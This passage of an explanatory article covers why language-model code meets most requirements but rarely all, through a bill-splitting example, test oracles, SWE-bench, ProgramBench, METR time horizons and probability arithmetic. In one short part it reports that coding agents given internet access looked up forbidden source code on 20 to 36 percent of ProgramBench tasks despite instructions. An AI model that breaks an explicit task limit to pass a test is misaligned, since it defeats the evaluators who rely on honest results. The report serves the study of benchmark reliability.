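# Nearly correct code: why language models meet most of a specification and miss the rest

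## What it means for code to meet a specification

A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from a large amount of text and produces new text on request, including computer code. Programmers use these models both to write new software and to change existing software. Each job starts from a specification, which states everything the program must do. A specification can consist of prose, worked examples, tests or logical formulas, and many combine several of these. A requirement is a single demand in the specification that someone can check separately.

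Language models now write programs that meet most of their requirements, but a much smaller share of those programs meets all of them. Here, "the gap" means the average share of requirements that programs meet minus the share of programs that meet every requirement.

### Tests and oracles

Programmers usually check whether a program meets a requirement by testing it. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected output. Software engineers call the source of the right answer the oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, and they trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. A list of expected results can serve as an oracle, and so can a reference program that computes them. Where neither exists, a person judges the output. Barr and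 colleagues treat people as the final source of right answers, since people know informal expectations and norms that no document contains.

An oracle can be wrong in two ways, which Cem Kaner describes in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. In a miss, the tester believes that a program passed when it did something wrong, and in a false alarm, the tester believes that it failed when it behaved properly. Kaner retells Doug Hoffman's argument that testers cannot fully avoid either kind of error, because nobody can write down every condition that matters before and after a test. For example, a program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 still passes a test that only checks whether the answer is 4.

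### Splitting a bill

Suppose that a restaurant's payment software needs a function, which is a small named piece of a program that takes inputs and returns a result. This function takes a bill in whole cents and a number of people, n, and returns what each person pays, also in whole cents. Its specification has three requirements:

1. The shares add up to the bill.
2. No two shares differ by more than one cent.
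3. If n is below 1, the function raises an error: it stops and signals a fault to the program that called it, instead of returning an answer.

A plausible attempt first checks n and raises an error if it is below 1. It then divides the bill by n, rounds down to a whole cent, charges everyone that amount, and adds whatever is left over to the last person's share. For 100 cents among 3 people, the rounded share is 33, which leaves one cent, so the shares are 33, 33 and 34. They add up to 100 and differ by at most one cent, so the function passes in this case.

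For 1,000 cents among 7 people, the share rounded down is 142 cents, which leaves six cents over. The function returns six shares of 142 and one of 148. The total is right, but the last person pays six cents more than everyone else, which breaks the requirement on equal shares. A correct version adds the leftover cents to the shares one at a time, so that six people pay 143 and one pays 142.

The fault appears only when the division leaves a remainder of two cents or more, which can't happen with two people. With three people, it appears for one of every three totals, but not for 100, 1,000 or 10,000 cents, which each leave a remainder of one cent. Groups of four or five divide those totals evenly. A programmer who tries one dollar, ten dollars and a hundred dollars on groups of two to five people will therefore see twelve correct answers. Most people would try those inputs because the right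 answers are easy to work out mentally. With seven people, the function fails on five of every seven totals. A test that checks only whether the shares add up to the bill will never catch the fault.

A test can also reject correct code. The specification in the example leaves open who pays the odd cent, so 34, 33, 33 is as good an answer as 33, 33, 34. If the tester listed only 33, 33, 34 as the expected result, a function that returns 34, 33, 33 will fail. A task is underspecified when its description leaves open something that the grader checks.

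### Three ways of being nearly right

The faulty bill function meets two of its three requirements. It fails the third whenever a bill leaves a remainder of two cents or more, and running it again does not help. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case from a published set of programming tasks in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*. The code had to convert the files in a folder, but it handled only those at the top level and skipped the ones in subfolders.

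Unreliability across attempts is a separate problem. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce different programs. Ten attempts at the bill function might give nine wholly correct programs and one that charges the last person too much, and a user who makes only one attempt might get the faulty one. Researchers describe this unreliability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

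A program can also pass most or all of its tests and miss an expectation that nobody wrote down. Suppose the restaurant has always charged the odd cent to whoever opened the table, who comes first in the list. A function that returns 33, 33, 34 meets all three written requirements but charges the odd cent to the wrong person. Conversely, a program can fail because the model added an expectation that the task didn't include. In one task that Sharifloo and colleagues inspected, the program had to go through every address in a range of network addresses. One model's code left out two special addresses, as programmers often do by convention, and failed because the task included them.

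### Why exactness matters

A person reading a report can usually tell what the writer meant despite a misplaced comma. But a program's output often goes to another program, which tolerates such errors only if somebody designed it to. Formatting errors are the simplest case. Sharifloo and colleagues describe a task that required results as text in quotation marks, such as "23". Programs with the right algorithm failed because they returned the digits without quotation marks.

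Exit codes work in the same way. When a command-line program ends, it returns a number, and by convention zero means success. If a backup program prints "disk full" but returns zero, a person reading the screen can see that something went wrong, but the script that started the program will treat the backup as successful and delete the originals. Error behaviour matters for the same reason. If the bill function returned an empty list for zero people instead of raising an error, the payment software could close the table without charging anyone.

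### How researchers grade code

Researchers once scored code from language models mainly by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) objected that a very large number of differently written programs do the same thing. They argued for measuring functional correctness, which counts a program as correct if it passes a set of tests. Their benchmark, HumanEval, is now of historical interest, but its method is still used. HumanEval has 164 problems, which they wrote by hand because models had already trained on much of the code on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Each problem gives the model a function's name and inputs and a short description. The model writes the rest, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem check whether it is correct.

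In one HumanEval problem, the task is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The English wording doesn't make clear whether positions are counted from zero or one. That part of the specification comes from an example in the description. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12, which is 5 plus 7, so counting starts at zero.

Most programming work involves changing large existing programs, and people now use coding agents to do it. *Agentic Much?* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes the loop. The model receives the task and requests a tool, such as one that searches files, edits a file or runs tests. The surrounding software runs the tool, records the output and returns it to the model, which then makes its next request. The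 loop ends when the model gives a final answer or after a set number of rounds. The surrounding software, including its tools, instructions and limits, is called the harness. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses the word in this sense for the core of Codex, the company's family of coding agents.

An agent can run the visible tests, read the failures and fix its program before submitting it. Hidden tests run only after submission. If the only visible test for the bill function splits 100 cents among 3 people, the faulty version passes, and the result gives the agent no reason to change it.

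*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known benchmark for changes to existing software. Its 2,294 tasks are drawn from about 90,000 pull requests, which are changes that programmers had proposed to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task is based on a pull request that the project accepted, that resolved an issue (a report of a bug or a request for a feature) and that also changed the project's tests. At least one test had to fail before the change and pass after it. The model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and must produce a patch, a proposed change to that codebase. The human programmers' patches edit about 33 lines on average.

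To grade a patch, the benchmark's software applies it to the codebase and runs two groups of hidden tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests failed before the human programmers' change and passed after it, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. "Pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after, so they check that the patch has not broken anything else. The patch must pass every test in both groups. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a partial repair, a repair that damages another feature and a missing patch count equally as failures.

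A strict rule like this is only as fair as the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user had reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. In the discussion, the project's programmers decided to add a warning that the setting was being phased out. The hidden test requires that warning word for word, but the user's report doesn't mention a warning. A patch that made the setting work would therefore fix the reported problem but fail the test.

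To remove such tasks, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for two problems, an underspecified description and tests that would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or more from any developer excluded the task. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks, though OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some of these also have faulty tests. A leaderboard of complete agents mixes the quality of the model with that of the harness, so the SWE-bench website also compares models in the same minimal harness, which provides only a command line.

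### Partial pass rate and full resolution

Test results allow two scores. The partial pass rate is the share of a task's tests that a program passes. Full resolution means passing every test of the task, with no partial credit. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, a benchmark of 10,000 problems from programming websites, reported both, under the names "test case average" and "strict accuracy". Let there be N tasks, numbered by i, and let the program for task i pass r_i of that task's t_i tests. Then, over the whole benchmark:

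$$\text{average partial pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r_i}{t_i}$$

$$\text{rate of full resolution} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } r_i = t_i}{N}$$

The upper formula gives a program credit for every test it passes. The lower one counts a program only if it passes all of them, so the rate of full resolution can never exceed the average partial pass rate.

Hendrycks and colleagues defended the partial score as a temporary aid because programs often passed some tests but missed the corner cases, so the strict score could hide real improvement while models were weak. They expected researchers might later use the strict score alone. Chen and colleagues did so right away when they ran their own model on APPS.

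The partial pass rate also depends heavily on which tests people write. Suppose four tests ask the faulty bill function to split 100 cents among 4, 3 and 0 people, and 1,000 cents among 7. It fails only the last, so its partial pass rate is 75 percent. Adding six tests with round sums and small groups would raise the rate to 90 percent with no change to the function. Full resolution is harder to inflate because one failed test is enough to fail the function, but it would also be wrong if the tests left out the seven-person case.

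Even with good tests, two sets of programs with the same average partial pass rate can have very different rates of full resolution, depending on whether the failures are spread over many programs or concentrated in a few. If ten programs each pass nine of their ten tests, the average partial pass rate is 90 percent and the rate of full resolution is zero. If nine programs pass every test and the tenth passes none, both rates are 90 percent.

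## Theory: how small error rates add up across many requirements

Elementary probability is enough to produce a large gap between meeting most requirements and meeting all of them. Suppose that a specification has n requirements and that a program meets each with probability p, regardless of whether it meets the others. Of the programs that meet one requirement, a share p also meet the next, so the chance of meeting both is p × p. Every further requirement multiplies the chance by p again:

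$$P(\text{all } n \text{ requirements met}) = p^n$$

If each requirement has one test, the average partial pass rate is p, regardless of the specification's length. The rate of full resolution is pⁿ, which falls with each added requirement. The gap between the two rates is p − pⁿ.

The benchmark *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic value for n. It uses 200 existing programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. A coding agent must rebuild each one from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. Hidden tests then compare the new program's behaviour with the original's. The tasks have between 224 and 14,645 tests each, with a median of 770.

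If a program passed each of 770 tests independently with probability 0.99, it would pass all of them about 0.04 percent of the time. At 0.999 per test, the figure rises to about 46 percent. An even chance of passing all 770 requires a per-test probability of about 0.9991, the 770th root of one half.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 40 | Chance of meeting all 770 |
|---|---|---|
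| 90% | 1.5% | practically zero |
| 99% | 67% | 0.04% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 46% |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 93% |

When errors are rare, the chance of passing every test, pⁿ, is close to e^(−n(1−p)), where n(1−p) is the average number of failed tests per program. If a specification is ten times as long, a model therefore needs an error rate one tenth as high to keep the same chance of full resolution. On the ProgramBench task with 14,645 tests, a model needs a 99.995 percent chance of passing each test to have an even chance of passing them all.

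### Tests that share a cause

Real tests are seldom independent. If a program returns the wrong exit code whenever it can't find a file, it will fail every test that involves a missing file, and one correction will fix all those failures. Suppose that the 770 tests depend on only 40 separate behaviours, with about 19 tests for each, and that the program gets each behaviour right with probability 0.99. It will then pass all the tests about 67 percent of the time, whereas it would almost never do so if each test were independent and had the same 0.99 chance of passing. The average partial pass rate is 99 percent in both cases. The number 40 is only an illustration.

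Some limits on the rate of full resolution hold whether or not the tests are independent. If each of n tests has a pass rate of p, the rate of full resolution is at most p, because a fully resolved program must pass every test. The rate is lowest when every failure falls in a different program, which gives 1 − n(1−p), or zero if that number is negative. With 770 tests and a pass rate of 99 percent on each, full resolution could lie anywhere from 0 to 99 percent. With a pass rate of 99.9 percent, the range is 23 to 99.9 percent.

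Differences between tasks also make failures cluster. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are so easy that programs pass every test, while on the other half they pass each test with probability 0.98. The average partial pass rate is again 99 percent, but programs fully resolve only 50 percent of tasks, nearly all from the easy half. Dependence can also lower the rate of full resolution. If repairing one feature tends to break another, programs will meet both requirements with probability below p × p.

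### The argument from single tokens

Some critics of language models have applied the same multiplication to the way the models write. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one based on those before it, a process called autoregressive generation. In March 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" at a debate at New York University. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) restates the argument and attributes it to LeCun and to *Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the limits of transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens is entirely right only about 37 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, a program of 1,000 tokens would be right about 0.004 percent of the time.

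During training, a model predicts the next token of text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found some evidence that these mistakes build up. In models of that time, total errors grew roughly with the square of the text's length, and the mismatch between training and use led to over 70 percent more errors when the model always chose the most likely next token. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) makes a similar argument, that a model cannot roll back an early error, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning.

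However, models now routinely write working programs of more than 1,000 tokens, so the premises can't all be right. One of them is that every token can go wrong in a way that matters. In a program, most tokens are brackets, keywords and repeated names that the earlier text nearly determines, and many of the rest are free choices, such as what to call a variable. *Beyond Exponential Decay* therefore separates k "key tokens", with error rate e_key, from the other n − k, whose error rate e_non is much lower:

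$$P(\text{text correct}) = (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If only 20 of the 1,000 tokens are key tokens, each with a 1 percent error rate, and the rest are always right, the program is correct about 82 percent of the time. In the restaurant example, the fault lies in the few tokens that determine who pays the leftover cents.

The argument also assumes that an error is final. A model can't take back a token, but a coding agent can edit its program after a test fails. Suppose an agent breaks each of 770 requirements with probability 0.01 and then repairs a share c of those faults. The chance of meeting each requirement rises to 1 − 0.01(1 − c). If the agent repairs half of its faults, the chance of meeting all 770 requirements rises from 0.04 percent to about 2 percent. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is 46 percent. This assumes that repairs do no new damage and that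 the agent has some way to notice each fault, which the tests it can see may not provide.

These replies refute the claim that a long text must be wrong. They don't refute the use of pⁿ for requirements, because there p describes the finished program. It already accounts for any corrections made along the way, and a program that still breaks a requirement at the end does not fully resolve the task.

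### How small gains lengthen tasks

The multiplication also works in the models' favour. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round and asked how many steps a model can complete in a row. If each step succeeds with probability p, and any error ruins the task, then the number of steps H at which the whole succeeds with probability s follows from p^H = s:

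$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99 percent accuracy, the task can have 69 steps for the same chance of success, and at 99.9 percent it can have 693. The improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent is less than one percentage point and would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it allows a task ten times as long.

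Sinha and colleagues then tested whether models behave this way on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

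Part of the reason was that step accuracy didn't stay constant. The researchers made a chosen share of a model's earlier answers wrong and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the more new errors the model made, and larger model size didn't reduce this effect. Errors therefore clustered in the same runs, contrary to the assumption that they are independent. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer.

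Such reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. With at least 80 percent accuracy, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 added up 432. By the formula, that fivefold difference corresponds to step accuracies of about 99.99 and 99.95 percent. Both models date from 2025, and adding numbers is far simpler than programming, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. Their scoring also gave no credit to a model that made an error and then recovered. Still, the experiment shows that a model capable of each step can fail at the task as a whole.

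### Why progress can look sudden

All-or-nothing scores also affect how progress looks. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of score might create the apparent jump in ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that scores such as exact match, which count an answer only if all of it is right, rise sharply while the probabilities that models give to the correct tokens improve smoothly over the same range.

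The formula pⁿ reproduces this effect. For a task with 40 independent requirements, raising p from 90 to 95, 99 and 99.9 percent increases the partial pass rate by less than ten points in all, but the full resolution rate goes from 1.5 to 13, 67 and 96 percent. Someone who saw only the full resolution rate might conclude that the models had suddenly acquired a skill.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that smoother scores remove some jumps but not others. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one with a given ability and one without it.

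The strict score is still valid. A smooth score is better for forecasting and for comparing models that all fail, but token probabilities are of no use to someone who needs a payment program that charges everyone correctly. Yang and colleagues report partial pass rates for ProgramBench, where no model fully resolved any task, but they consider these rates meaningful only for comparing models, since one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. If the strict score jumps when p passes some level, the program's usefulness may well jump there too.

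### Task horizons and a constant failure rate

Researchers can compare the formula's prediction with data on longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people and ran AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. Its 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. Each attempt is scored as a pass or a fail.

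Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. His rationale was that a longer task has more steps, any of which can end the attempt. This is pⁿ with minutes in place of requirements. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). Setting that to 0.8 gives

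$$t_{80} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\,h \approx 0.322\,h$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close given the noise.

A constant failure rate fits Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, much less well. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, published by The Decoder, reports METR's original estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. A constant failure rate predicts 93 minutes at 80 percent. Claude Mythos Preview seems to deviate in the same direction, though the evidence is thinner. METR added it to its page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, with a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable. If its 50 percent horizon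 is at least 16 hours, a constant failure rate predicts an 80 percent horizon of at least 5.2 hours. *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, published by Blockchain.News, gives a second-hand figure of just "over three hours".

These shortfalls don't by themselves suggest that reliability falls off faster than the simple formula implies, because METR reads both horizons from a curve fitted to the results on all tasks. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β), so for a given h, anything that flattens the curve shortens the 80% horizon.

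A few failures on very easy tasks are enough to flatten the curve. METR (2026) changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes succeeded. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. For recent models, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be a little over three hours. The constant rate would then predict an 80% horizon of about 60 minutes, compared with a fitted 54 minutes. METR did not report this combination for Opus 4.5, so it is an outer limit, but the choice of curve could account for much of the mismatch.

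The data have other weaknesses. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had made all its curves slightly too flat, and the figures for Opus 4.5 date from before the correction. METR (2026) puts the usual uncertainty in time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for Opus 4.5. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI agents. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls in that range, so a small change in success rates can move it a lot.

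Ord himself gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis that let the failure rate change during a task. It used the Weibull curve, which puts the chance of success on a task of length t at e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. A k of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a k below 1 means that failure becomes less likely the further the agent gets. Estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6. With that value, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 falls from 93 minutes to about 44, still well above 27. Ord said the model's results puzzled him.

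Even the apparent decline in failure rates may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on the hard half of the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the easy half, with a constant failure rate in each group. Its overall 50% horizon is 49 minutes and its 80% horizon is 7 minutes, whereas a single constant rate with the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The hard tasks account for most of the early failures, so the longer tasks that the agent completes are mostly easy ones, and the failure rate seems to decline.

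*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's with β of 1 or less is compatible with a falling, constant or rising failure rate within each task, if tasks differ enough in difficulty. Zhao then used repeated attempts at the same tasks to distinguish these cases and found no evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the results even favoured a rising rate. That conclusion depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and the paper is a single-author preprint for which AI assistants did much of the mathematics.

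The disagreement matters most for near-perfect reliability. With a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, or roughly four minutes for Opus 4.5. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although both fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because an accurate estimate would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

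## Benchmarks that give no credit for partial success

Short tasks are a poor measure of near-perfect reliability. A large task with hundreds of tests is a more direct measure if a program must pass every test to get credit. ProgramBench, whose test counts illustrated the formula pⁿ, scores programs this way. Two other benchmarks apply related rules, one to programs that agents extend in stages and the other to electronic circuits.

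### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Yang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built ProgramBench from open-source programs on GitHub. For each program, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 first turned the source code into an executable, the form a computer runs directly. The agent then wrote tests by running the executable on many inputs and recording its printed output, its exit code and the files it created. It also measured which lines of the source code its tests had run and kept adding tests to reach the rest.

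Some of these tests were too weak to catch an obviously wrong program. Without quality checks, a trivial dummy program passed 18.5 percent of a task's tests on average. Automatic checks for weak tests cut that to 3.7 percent, and Yang and colleagues then deleted the tests the dummy still passed. They also discarded every test that the original program didn't pass consistently. That left 248,853 tests for the 200 programs.

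The agent receives the executable, its documentation and any sample files that it couldn't make itself, such as images. It can't read the executable's contents, so it can't convert the program back into source code. It picks a programming language, writes the new program and submits it within six hours.

The agent also has no internet access, because models cheated when they had it. In a trial, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but told them not to look for the original source code. Nine AI judges then reviewed each run. For three of the four models, a majority of the judges found cheating on 20 to 36 percent of tasks. In most of those cases, the agent had looked up the source code.

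In SWE-bench, a hidden test could require a warning that the task never mentioned. ProgramBench avoids this problem because the original executable is both specification and oracle. An agent can find the right answer to any hidden test by running the same command, though it has to think of trying that command. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the executable's documentation.

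Even so, a program that passes every test may not be a complete copy of the original, because no finite number of tests can show that two programs are the same. In a sample of 100 tasks, the tests ran an average of 79.7 percent of the original's source lines, compared with 56.8 percent for the developers' own tests. Coverage varied widely, though. It was 13 percent for Doxygen, which generates documentation from source code, so a copy could pass every test and still lack much of what Doxygen does. The tests also don't measure speed or memory use.

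### Results at publication

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues reported results for nine models, all run in the same minimal harness. None fully resolved a task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95 percent of the tests on 3.0 percent of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 2.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6 percent. The other six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not pass 95 percent of the tests on any task.

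Most of the programs weren't nearly correct. Only 207 of the 1,800 that the nine models wrote passed at least 75 percent of their tests. The zeros in May therefore came mainly from programs with large parts missing or wrong, and only occasionally from programs with one or two faults.

In 98.1 percent of runs, the agent submitted its program before reaching any limit, so lack of time doesn't explain the results. GPT-5.4 typically stopped after 17 commands, and in 39.5 percent of its runs it never modified an existing file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands and still rarely got close to a full pass. Both models submitted programs with faults that further comparison with the original could have exposed.

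Yang and colleagues report the 95 percent level only as a stopgap while few models resolve any task. It allows 38 failures on a task with 770 tests, the median, and 732 on the largest task. On the benchmark's website, they are more critical of the average share of tests passed, calling it "extremely misleading" as a main score because every task includes very easy tests, such as checks of whether an option exists or of the program's help text. The share of tests passed therefore doesn't reliably show how much of the program works.

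### Nineteen failed tests in cmatrix

One of the simpler programs in ProgramBench is cmatrix, which fills a terminal window with falling characters in the style of the film *The Matrix*. SuanNi's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, when allowed to reason at great length, wrote a copy that failed 19 tests. Since every ProgramBench task has at least 224 tests, the copy must have passed more than 91 percent of them.

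Two small faults caused all 19 failures. The first concerned colour names, which a user can type when starting the program. The original ignores capitalisation in these names, but the copy compared them exactly, so it accepted "green" and rejected "Green" and "GREEN".

The second fault was in the exit codes. The original returns 0 if the user asks for a colour that doesn't exist and 1 if the graphics library fails to start. The copy returned 1 in both cases. Eight tests failed because of this, so the colour names caused the other eleven failures if no test failed for both reasons.

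The copy's exit code for an invalid colour was a fault because the task was to reproduce the original, and a script that relied on the original's exit code would break. This was so even though the copy's behaviour was more sensible by the usual convention, where zero means success. Running one command with a colour name in capitals and another with an invented colour, then checking the second command's exit code, would have exposed both faults.

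In its default setting, GPT-5.5 made different mistakes on the same program. Many command-line programs accept two hyphens as a sign that no more options follow, but GPT-5.5's copy treated them as an unknown option, printed the help text and stopped. The copy also treated a moment without any key press as the end of input, and ignored the keyboard from then on.

With more reasoning, GPT-5.5 passed every test. At the "high" setting, it tried more than forty combinations of options on the original program, noted the exit codes and error messages, and wrote a C program that it corrected in five places. At the "xhigh" setting, it wrote the program in Python after 27 steps of testing. Kilian Lieret, a lead developer of ProgramBench, announced the benchmark's first solved task in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (2026).

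Lieret doesn't describe the faults in the Opus program, so this account of them relies on SuanNi's second-hand summary. That summary may contain errors, since it gives the same cost and number of model calls for both successful GPT-5.5 runs, even though the runs proceeded differently. The faults it lists are specific and plausible, but the count of 19 may be wrong.

### Scores since May 2026

The ProgramBench leaderboard of 11 May 2026 shows how much extra reasoning changed each score. All the runs used the same 200 tasks and harness.

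| Model and setting | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed | Tasks fully resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, default | 3.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, xhigh | 4.5% | 0% |

When GPT-5.5's reasoning effort was raised from high to xhigh, the number of tasks on which it passed at least 95 percent of the tests rose from 10 to 27, but it still fully resolved only one. This pattern is expected for programs with hundreds of tests, because if each test passes independently with probability p, the chance of passing all n tests is pⁿ.

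Scores rose steeply over the following months, though the later figures, both second-hand, are harder to interpret. A copy of the ProgramBench leaderboard dated 22 October shows Claude Opus 5.5 reaching the 95 percent level on 141 of the 200 tasks, or 70.5 percent. A copy of a separate leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests of models, dated 9 November, shows Claude Fable 5.2 at 19 percent but doesn't make clear what the score measures.

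An earlier result helps to identify the Vals AI measure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes a score of 7.00 percent, plus or minus 1.81 points, which matches the ProgramBench score for that model in the copied leaderboard. If a model succeeds on 14 of 200 tasks and each task counts only as a success or a failure, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.07 \times 0.93}{199}} \approx 0.0181$$

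This is exactly the stated margin. An average of partial pass rates would match it only by coincidence, so the score probably counts whole tasks. For both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, these are more likely to be fully resolved tasks than tasks at the 95 percent level, because GPT-5.5 had already reached 13.5 percent by the latter measure in May, and the Fable 5.1 score ranked third of 66.

Subtracting one rate from the other gives the share of near misses only if both come from the same runs, as in the May table. The figures 70.5 and 19 describe different models, and the testers may have used different harnesses, so the difference does not show that half of all tasks end as near misses. The set-up can also vary between leaderboards. Mercor, a company that supplies data for AI training, lists the benchmark of Yang and colleagues with 100 tasks and a highest score of 4.3 percent. A single run on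 100 tasks graded pass or fail can only give a whole-number percentage, so Mercor must have averaged several runs or scored the tasks in some other way.

Even with these uncertainties, the results are evidence against any fixed ceiling on exactness. In May, the best models fully resolved at most one task each. By the likely reading of the Vals AI scores, Fable 5.1 resolved 14 and Fable 5.2 resolved 38. A difference in harness could explain part of that rise, but a model still produced dozens of programs that passed every test, which no model had done half a year before. The rise doesn't show how soon models will resolve the remaining tasks, because the easier programs may account for most of the progress. In May, all the models scored higher on small command-line tools than on large systems such as FFmpeg, which processes video and audio.

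Some of the progress could also come from memorization. The source code of all 200 programs is public, and Yang and colleagues assume that the models saw it in training. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026), which reports independent reruns on three C programs including cmatrix, raises the possibility that this exposure inflates scores, especially for newer models. One of the two replies Yang and colleagues gave in May was that scores near zero left little for memorization to explain, but this argument weakens as scores rise.

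They also replied with an experiment that required agents to use a different programming language from the original's, so that they couldn't simply copy remembered code. Scores dropped noticeably for the two Claude Opus models, improved by 4.2 percent for each of the three GPT models, and barely changed for the rest. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, though the experiment can't rule it out for the Opus models or for models released later. GPT-5.5's version of cmatrix, at least, can't be a word-for-word copy, because it is in Python and the original is in C.

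The tests may also keep the highest possible score below 100 percent. Yang and colleagues state that all the original programs pass their tests. But according to the documentation for the benchmark's version on Harbor, a platform for running agents on benchmarks, even the originals should average slightly below a perfect score, partly because of flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same program. If a program must pass every test to get credit, a perfect copy can fail because of one flaky test.

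### Extending a program in stages

ProgramBench gives an agent a fixed target, whereas most software changes after its first version. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests how agents handle such changes. An agent writes a program to an initial specification, then has to extend its own code as the specification changes or grows over several stages, called checkpoints. Hidden tests grade the program at each checkpoint.

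In the restaurant example, the first checkpoint might require splitting a bill equally. The second could add a tip, and the third could let one person pay for a bottle of wine alone. A programmer who designed the first version only for equal shares might have to rewrite much of it by the third checkpoint.

The benchmark has three solve rates, each of which is a share of checkpoints:

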